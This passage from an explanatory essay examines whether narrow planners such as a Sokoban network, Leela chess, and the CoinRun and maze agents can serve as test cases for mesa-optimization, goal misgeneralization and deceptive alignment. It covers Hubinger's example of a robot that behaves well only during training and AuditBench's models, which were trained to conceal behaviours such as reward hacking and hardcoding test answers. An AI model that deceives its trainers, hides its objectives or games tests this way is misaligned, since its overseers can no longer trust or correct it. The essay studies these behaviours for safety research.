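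The network is therefore a mesa-optimizer on the loose reading, but no one has shown that it is one on the strict reading. Taufeeque and colleagues' own definition of search, from their 2024 paper, fits the loose reading better. It requires a network to represent competing plans explicitly and choose the one with the highest value, but not to represent separately what makes a plan valuable.

The strict reading is closer to the original worry that a model might competently pursue its objective in situations unlike its training. To do that, the model needs an objective that still ranks plans sensibly in those situations. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches would have such a coherent objective, but they conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

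Researchers may be able to change one part of the Sokoban network's goal, which is where a box should go. Several of the network's channels mark the positions of targets, so researchers could activate one of these channels on an empty square and see whether the network brings a box there. Even if it did, the goal would still be to put a box on a marked square. The forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which describes earlier work at FAR.AI, makes a similar point about a maze network. That network can connect any two points, which technically makes it a learned optimizer, but the post considers it of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers because it can pursue so few kinds of goal.

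### Search without a representation of winning

The chess network may be even further from the strict definition. Jenner says it could search without representing the aim of winning, because he thinks any search inside Leela would be specific to chess and would probably rely on many heuristics. For example, Leela might follow checks and captures first, abandon lines that lose the queen, and favour lines that leave the enemy king without a safe square. Training would have kept these rules because they help win games, but none of them would refer to winning. Jenner thinks Leela is quite unlikely to contain a retargetable search, one that would pursue a different goal if someone replaced a single internal representation. His group did not look for one directly.

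Leela's value head complicates this because it estimates the chance of winning. But the value head and the policy are separate outputs, and the look-ahead experiments concerned the policy. To show that Leela chooses moves by their effect on its chance of winning, researchers would have to find an estimate of that chance inside the network, change it for one line of play, and see whether the preferred move changed as predicted. The preference for safe moves in Leela's late layers can override a winning line that the earlier layers favour, which is a reason to doubt that researchers would find a single objective.

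### Just retarget the search

If a model did have a search with a replaceable goal, developers might be able to align the model by replacing that goal. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes this in the forum post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* and calls it "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would first find the model's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. They would then find the search process and rewire it to look for plans that achieve that target. This would remove the problem of inner alignment, because developers would set the mesa-objective directly. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

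The proposal assumes that the model has a usable concept of the target and that its search can be redirected to it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that the systems that matter will search this way. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then most of its skill lies in generating them. If developers changed only the goal it uses to choose among them, it would still choose from plans suited to the old goal.

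Wentworth replied that many of the shortcuts in an efficient search suit the environment rather than one particular goal, so a search with a new goal could still use them. He also argued that people can apply the same abilities to very different goals, citing someone whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books to other countries by Christmas. If a model reuses its search for smaller problems within a larger one, developers would replace only the goal of the outermost search and let the model set the smaller goals itself. Shah accepted that a model could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in it. But he expected real systems to be more closely adapted to their training tasks, and search to be only a small part of how they work.

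Another participant in the discussion used Stockfish as an example. A programmer could easily set its search to keep as many pawns as possible instead of trying to win. But Stockfish also relies on an evaluation that estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win, and on endgame tables, which list the result of best play when only a few pieces remain. Both would be useless for keeping pawns, so the programmer would have to develop a new evaluation and compute new tables. Until then, the engine would pursue its new goal badly. One reply was that a system this specialised would not be general enough to pose the greatest risks.

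The Sokoban network gives some support to each side. The kernels that extend a path encode how pushes work, so they could serve any goal that involves moving a box somewhere, as Wentworth would expect, but the kernels that start paths at targets serve only one goal. In Sokoban and chess, the goal never changes during training, so nothing would push a network to keep its goal separate. An open-ended agent gets a new goal with every instruction, so a replaceable goal would be more useful to it. The apparent lack of retargetable search in narrow planners is therefore only weak evidence about whether open-ended agents have it.

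### The coin and the wall

Researchers have seen agents competently pursue the wrong goal, but nobody has shown that the networks involved search. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, from the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the right end. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

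An agent can collect the coin often without trying to. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It seems to have collected most coins because they were on its path.

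Even when an agent has learned the wrong goal, that goal is hard to identify from behaviour. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the end wall passable. An agent seeking the critic's highest estimates would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to give high estimates for being at the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this agent to explain misgeneralization, and describes it as going to the coin's original location. Moving right fits the wall test better, though the report's description is a natural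 interpretation of the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels.

Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal definition of misgeneralization that depends only on behaviour. It compares two explanations of an observed route τ. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function R, or it is a "device" that follows some fixed policy d without regard to any goal. The probability of the route under each explanation is

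p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

where η is the probability of each reward function or policy before anyone sees the route. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in new conditions but its routes are more likely, on average, under the first explanation. The researchers tried this on routes they had generated in a small grid world. A route to the goal's old position had a probability of 99.99% of coming from a goal-directed agent, while one that got stuck after a change of starting point had a probability of about 7%. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

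The definition does not mention search, and an agent that just moved right and jumped over obstacles could satisfy it. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that misgeneralization can occur without it. In another of their experiments, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. A learned tendency to pick up keys would explain this without any planning.

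Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could cope with coins anywhere. Training on even a few levels where "get the coin" and "move right" earn different rewards can therefore correct the goal.

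### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within the five-by-five area at the top right. The researchers put the cheese elsewhere and studied about 5,000 mazes where the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner.

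The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and often went towards the corner in the others. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, only a moderate improvement on the 71.4% from always guessing that it would. These were the distances from the corner to the cheese, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path. Even after controlling for path length, the network was more likely to pursue cheese that was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. A single rule that weighs the position of the cheese against that of the corner would also fit these results.

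About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. Replacing their activations with ones from another maze changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

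The steering had limits. To measure it, they took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the network gave to the n steps leading to a chosen square and calculated their geometric mean,

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Across all squares in 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. Steering was harder for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

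The maze network comes closer than Leela to having a replaceable goal, although nobody has shown that it looks ahead. But the edits may change what the network detects, not what it pursues. A high value in a cheese-tracking channel could have the same effect as seeing cheese at that spot. Another edit supports this interpretation, since subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. To show that the goal itself can be replaced, the researchers would have to make the network pursue something else it could see, or avoid cheese it had detected.

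### Goals left over from training

More recently, researchers have tried to predict which goals training will produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had shapes or colours that no agent had trained on.

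To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

For example, a lead of 2 gives A a probability of 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. These agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so training had not required a consistent ranking. The result is relevant to the footnote by Hubinger and colleagues because it suggests that a network can have fairly coherent preferences even when no search has been demonstrated in it. However, choosing between two objects in a maze is a very limited test of coherence.

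The order of training also affected the agents' preferences. After training on the second object, they still favoured features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value the shared feature more and learned to value the second object's new feature less. Developers also train language models in several stages, so an early goal might persist in them, but these experiments did not test this.

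It is harder to predict which feature an agent will follow across experiments. Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In each experiment, the training reward was consistent with following either feature, so the outcome must have depended on other details, such as how easily the network could detect each one.

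Another approach changes the training objective. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so it puts little weight on rare levels where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead proposes minimizing maximum regret, where regret is how much less reward an agent gets in a level than the best possible policy would. Suppose an agent with the wrong goal loses one point in 1% of levels and nothing in the others. Its average loss is only 0.01 points, but its maximum regret is 1, so minimizing maximum regret puts much more weight on correcting the goal. The paper proves that misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward but not when it approximately minimizes maximum regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although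 they did not always find the policy with the lowest maximum regret.

Researchers still have no established way to determine a language-model agent's goal, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). In its case study, a language model moves through a grid towards a goal. Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned about its move, the activations held less information about the map and more about the next action. But the researchers had set this goal themselves. A goal that came from training would be harder to find, because they would not know in advance what to look for.

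## Are narrow planners good test cases for mesa-optimization?

Researchers can check a tool for finding an AI system's goals by trying it on a system whose goals they already know. Nobody knows a commercial language model's goals in advance, so some researchers have proposed testing these tools on narrow planners. Others doubt that they would learn much from this about the systems they are worried about.

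A game-playing network has several advantages as a test case. Anyone who knows the rules can work out which moves are good, and the training reward is a short formula. The Sokoban network is small enough that Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect every channel by hand. Training also takes little enough compute to repeat many times, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents. The Sokoban network can't do harm, whatever its goal is, because it can only push boxes in a game.

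Another reason to use narrow planners as test cases was that researchers could start early. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems. Researchers who waited for such systems would have had to develop their methods on models that might already be dangerous.

Sokoban is of limited help in checking claims about a network's goal, because researchers know the game's rules, the best moves and the training reward, but not what the network learned to pursue. In CoinRun, an agent rewarded for reaching the coin learned to move right instead. If a tool's output suggested that the Sokoban network aims to finish levels quickly, researchers couldn't tell whether this was correct, because the network might have learned a goal that only resembles its reward. To know the network's goal in advance, they have to build it in themselves.

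### Building in a known reward

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both Sokoban papers while at FAR.AI, proposes a cycle of research in the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*. Researchers first build toy models that contain a known representation of reward, then test whether probes and similar tools can find it. They try the successful tools on more realistic models and use what they learn to design better toy models. The motivation is the idea that an AI system with long-term goals would have reason to acquire resources, since they help with almost any goal.

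The planning in the first toy models was very easy to work out, and Garriga-Alonso came to consider these models unrealistic. The next step was to replicate DeepMind's Sokoban network. The hypothesis was that such a network would contain candidate plans, each with an evaluation that a probe could read. Garriga-Alonso avoided language models because their goals seemed hard to probe for. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Garriga-Alonso described the later stages of the research plan, which were to understand how small models represent long-term aims and turn them into actions, then move on to somewhat larger models and finally frontier language models.

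The Sokoban results support part of the hypothesis, because the network holds competing routes and the strength of a route's activations works somewhat like an evaluation. But these experiments did not test whether a tool can recover a known goal, because nobody had planted one in the network. The researchers also found no separate representation of a goal. *Pacing Outside the Box* set a longer-term aim to detect mesa-optimizers automatically and to understand and change their goals. So far, researchers have changed the Sokoban network's plans but not its goal.

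Garriga-Alonso has since become more optimistic about alignment in general. The blog post *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that AI systems are largely coming to share their users' intentions, although Garriga-Alonso is not fully convinced of this. Because the argument is based on research with language models, it doesn't count against practising on toy models, but it suggests that evidence from language models now matters more to one of the main supporters of that approach.

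### Grandmasters and babies

The forum post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023) argues that it will be hard to learn about search in a toy model and apply the lesson to a larger one. It compares a neural network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to work through a tree of possibilities, so he or she relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. According to the post, networks probably use a complicated stack of heuristics in a similar way, with some elements of search mixed in.

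The post also predicts that these heuristics will depend on context, so that GPT-3, for example, would use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, even though a single search algorithm could play both. If so, a circuit that researchers find in a chess network might have no counterpart even in another game. The post suggests that studying how toy networks play chess may therefore reveal little about how future models might plan a takeover, and compares it to studying how babies plan hand movements to understand how adults would plan a takeover.

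The main argument is that a network has limited space for search. If a network with n layers could do only n steps of a tree search, it would probably do better with heuristics. A network that doesn't reuse its layers would also need a separate copy of the search step in each one, which seems wasteful.

Commenters questioned several of these points. One replied that networks can pack many functions into the same activations, so they might have room for a copy of a useful step in every layer. The commenter also cited experiments in which transformers seemed to fit a model to examples in their input by something like gradient descent. In one experiment, a probe for the solution appeared to become more accurate with each layer, as it would if each layer improved on the previous layer's estimate.

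Another commenter agreed that findings from toy models may not transfer directly, but argued that researchers who don't yet know how to study planning in any network should start with a simple one. The reply was that toy models are better than nothing, but that understanding them no longer seemed likely to reveal much about how GPT-4 optimizes. These positions are compatible, because researchers can have good reason to practise methods on a small network without having any reason to expect the same mechanism in a larger one.

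### Did the networks learn clean procedures?

Later work can check the post's prediction that networks trained on problems people usually solve with an optimization algorithm would not learn to apply the same procedure repeatedly. Its examples were mazes, chess and the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit). The post called a method "clean" if it repeats one simple step or would be easy to write as a short program.

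The Sokoban network repeats a simple step, using the same kernels to extend every path. The maze network DT-Net behaves much like a short program that fills in dead ends. Both results go against the prediction as stated, although neither network is perfectly tidy.

Both networks are also recurrent, and the post warned that its arguments would need rethinking if networks became more recurrent. Its argument about wasteful copies doesn't apply to these two networks, so they are a weak test of its reasoning.

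Transformers are a better test because each layer has its own weights. Yet in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the small transformers that learned to search graphs repeated the same kind of step in layer after layer, the repetition that the post described as wasteful. One of the people who wrote the post had said that finding the standard algorithm in a network trained on the knapsack problem would change their view considerably, and the graph result is similar. However, the transformers learned to search reliably only from data that made shortcuts useless.

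Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, help explain why the data matter so much. They studied a simplified transformer that has to decide which points in a graph are connected. They proved that a network with L layers can do this exactly if the graph's diameter (the greatest distance between any two connected points) is at most

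3^L

so three layers are enough for a diameter of 27. When most training graphs are within this limit, the network learns the exact algorithm. Larger graphs instead push it towards a heuristic based on how many links each point has. Ordinary transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the researchers removed the graphs that were too large. The post was therefore partly right about limited depth. A network tends to learn heuristics when its training problems need more steps than it has layers for, but it can learn a clean procedure when they don't.

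Leela fits the prediction better. Sandmann and colleagues compared the network's ranking of the legal moves after each layer with its final ranking. The correlation was close to zero up to the middle layers and rose sharply in the last few. A network that repeatedly improved one answer would probably approach its final ranking more gradually. Leela is also unreliable at very short calculations. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and in about half of those the player needs only two moves. Even so, Leela reuses some attention heads across many kinds of position.

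The prediction fails for recurrent networks, holds fairly well for chess, and depends on the training data for transformers that search graphs. Developers don't design most language-model training data to rule out shortcuts, so it is still reasonable to expect messy heuristics within a single pass. When a model reasons in writing, it reuses the same layers for every word, so the argument from limited depth has little bearing on planning in that text.

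### "Only mildly useful"

Jenner also doubted that narrow planners would help much with safety, after having found look-ahead in one. In the LessWrong post about the chess study by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner calls the results interesting scientifically but "only mildly useful for AI safety". (The post presents this as a personal view that the co-authors may not share.)

Three of the project's original aims concerned the value of its results. The main one, which Jenner puts at about 35% of the motivation, was practice in describing complicated algorithms inside a network at a high level, without working out every detail. Obtaining a simple but real model organism of search and finding out whether search arises naturally each made up about 10%. Much of the rest was that the project seemed fun and would build research skills.

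Jenner was less interested in the two aims about search from the start, because Jenner did not expect to find the compact, explicit objective that the usual safety arguments are about. Jenner also doubts that a vague, high-level understanding of a network would be directly useful for safety. Researchers looking for one safety-relevant part of a network might be able to find it with a probe, without understanding the whole algorithm.

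Taufeeque and colleagues understood their Sokoban network well enough to explain why it failed on large boards and to extend its range, so a detailed account of a planner is possible and has practical uses. But they did not find the kind of objective Jenner had in mind either.

The compact objective may also be the wrong thing to look for. An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without explicit search, so some alignment researchers would prefer that work on misaligned behaviour not be limited to systems that search. On that view, the CoinRun and maze agents, which nobody has shown to plan, are more useful test cases than Leela.

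The chess project also used a weaker network to filter out easy cases, a method that may be useful elsewhere. Researchers could do the same with two language models of different strength, without assuming that either plans as Leela does.

### Deceptive alignment

Narrow planners are least useful for studying deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues use this term for a mesa-optimizer that has a different objective from the one its training rewards but behaves as if it shared that objective, so that training will not change it. They list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have an objective that extends beyond its next parameter update. It must be able to model that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

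They illustrate the incentive with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. There are two training episodes, followed by three in which nobody changes the robot. If it goes to B during training, its trainers modify it to go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can reach B in all three later ones. A robot that understood all this would therefore go to A during training and to B afterwards.

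The Sokoban network meets none of these conditions, as far as anyone knows. Its input is a picture of the board, which contains no information about training, human observers or possible changes to its parameters. Leela's input is equally limited. If either network never behaves deceptively, that is no evidence about whether a language model trained on text about how developers train and test AI systems would.

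Researchers could try to add the missing information, for example with a light on the grid that shows whether training is ongoing. If they rewarded the agent for going to A when the light is on and to B when it is off, it would probably learn to do so. But it would only have learned two responses to a light, without needing to represent that training modifies it or to choose A to avoid being modified. The experiment would reproduce the behavior expected from deceptive alignment without the reasoning that is supposed to cause it.

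Small agents can still test some earlier steps in the argument. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system may first become competent at pursuing a proxy, something that usually goes along with the reward, and only later come to pursue the reward itself. They reason that a proxy requires fewer parts of the network to work together. Researchers could test this by comparing copies of a network saved at many points in training. The Sokoban network is one weak example, since its way of choosing routes formed early and further training did not make it account for the penalty on each step. This is consistent with learning a proxy first, but not with correcting it later.

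### Test cases made from language models

Researchers who want a test subject with more knowledge of the world can plant a goal or habit in a language model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. The researchers trained their model to conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from its training process in ways that its developers did not intend. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it.

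A contest like this works only once for each team, because people can't forget the answer. Later researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, and Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to a much larger set of models. They trained copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to each have one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others show up only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

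An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or changed the models' activations helped only in some cases. They worked best on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools.

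Sometimes a tool found the relevant information but the agent didn't recognise it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A tool picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent went on asking general questions about code and puzzles. Researchers could easily miss this problem when they study narrow planners, because with a Sokoban network they already know to look for the routes of boxes.

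How researchers plant a behaviour can also affect which tools seem to work. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. As a side effect, the original training had lowered the quality of the models' ordinary conversation to 85.7% of the base model's level, and their written reasoning scored only 46.7% on a measure of similarity to the base model's.

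Wang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by retraining the models on the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues adapted for Leela, also tended to recover the hidden rule better in the models whose general abilities had improved most. In another collection, of 19 models, the logit lens's success correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.76). These are correlations, but they suggest that someone who tested the logit lens only on damaged models would underrate it.

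They recommend moving a trained model partway back towards the original. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after training, the new weights are

W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁

where q is between 0 and 1. A lower q undoes more of the damage but also weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers have to find a value that keeps enough of both.

These findings make it harder to argue that a tool will work on language models because it worked on a network that plays Sokoban. Even among models built from the same Llama network, tools that helped on models trained one way made results worse on models trained another way. A convolutional network that plays Sokoban differs from a language model far more than these models differ from each other. But test cases built from language models have the same problem, since nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best resembles how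 a harmful goal would arise in practice.

Small agents have an advantage as test cases because the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right and the maze agent's attraction to the corner both arose in ordinary training, which is also how a language model would acquire a goal that its developers did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues instead planted a behaviour with narrow training, and they acknowledge that it may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely.

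Concealment is more realistic in the language models, because researchers can question them and they can give misleading answers. But researchers trained the AuditBench models to hide their behaviours. The benchmark therefore tests whether investigators can uncover hidden behaviours, and doesn't show whether a model would start hiding them on its own.

### Now that capable agents exist

The argument for starting early is much weaker now that researchers can study language-model agents that complete long tasks, plan in writing and know a good deal about AI training. Researchers no longer need game players as stand-ins to learn how such agents plan.

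However, researchers with access to capable agents can't necessarily work out how those agents function internally. Nobody has explained planning inside a language model in as much detail as in the Sokoban network. Narrow planners remain useful when researchers need to examine a whole mechanism, or to train a network many times while changing one condition.

Narrow planners are also useful for finding weaknesses in interpretability methods. The Sokoban studies showed that a probe can predict a move without reading the information that drives the move, and Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with language-model agents. The two kinds of system probably plan very differently, but the same caution about probes applies to both.

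A newer use of narrow planners is to test how well AI agents do research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained Sokoban network to six agents based on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents had to find out whether the network forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. They worked in an environment called Station, where they could run experiments, write papers and read each other's work. They had no internet access and did not receive the results of the original study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote.

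Du and Chung divided that study into 11 findings. Over three runs, the agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. The agents did best at finding information with probes. They were weaker at explaining how the plans develop and at changing the plans through interventions, and they missed the finding that the network plans both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. An AI model graded the reports, and a human expert who did not know which system wrote each one largely agreed with its grades.

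The agents may have already known some of the answers, since their models date from 2026 and the original study appeared in 2025. But memory alone is unlikely to explain the result, because other research systems using the same models recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the findings. Station itself recovered 57.9% when Du and Chung removed the supervising agent and the agents' regular reviews of their own progress, two features designed to keep agents working on one question. The loss was especially large for interventions, which require agents to build on earlier results.

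The agents were worse at choosing new questions. A researcher from the original study rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond the study's findings, and scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The most common complaint was that they focused on minor details. If agents improve at this work, they could produce detailed accounts of many more networks than people have had time to study.

A narrow planner suits this kind of test because researchers already understand it well enough to notice what the agents miss. Published answers will become less useful as new models train on them, but researchers can train a new network on a changed game or with an unusual reward much more cheaply than they can produce a new language model.

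How useful a narrow planner is therefore depends on the claim that researchers want to test.

| Type of claim | Can a narrow planner test it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning can arise in training | Yes | One well-understood example is enough, and the Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone |
| Planning is common | Only among similar game networks | To estimate how many language-model agents plan, researchers have to examine a range of those agents |
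| Planning takes a particular form | Only for similar designs and tasks | Kernels that extend a path suit a grid, and even Leela works differently |
| A tool for finding plans or goals works | In part | A small network can expose a misleading tool, but researchers have to repeat any success on language models |
| Training produces certain goals | In part | Small agents show how a reward can leave the goal open and how training order affects it, but not which goals a language model will acquire |
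| Deceptive alignment occurs | No | Existing game networks have no known representation of their training or overseers |
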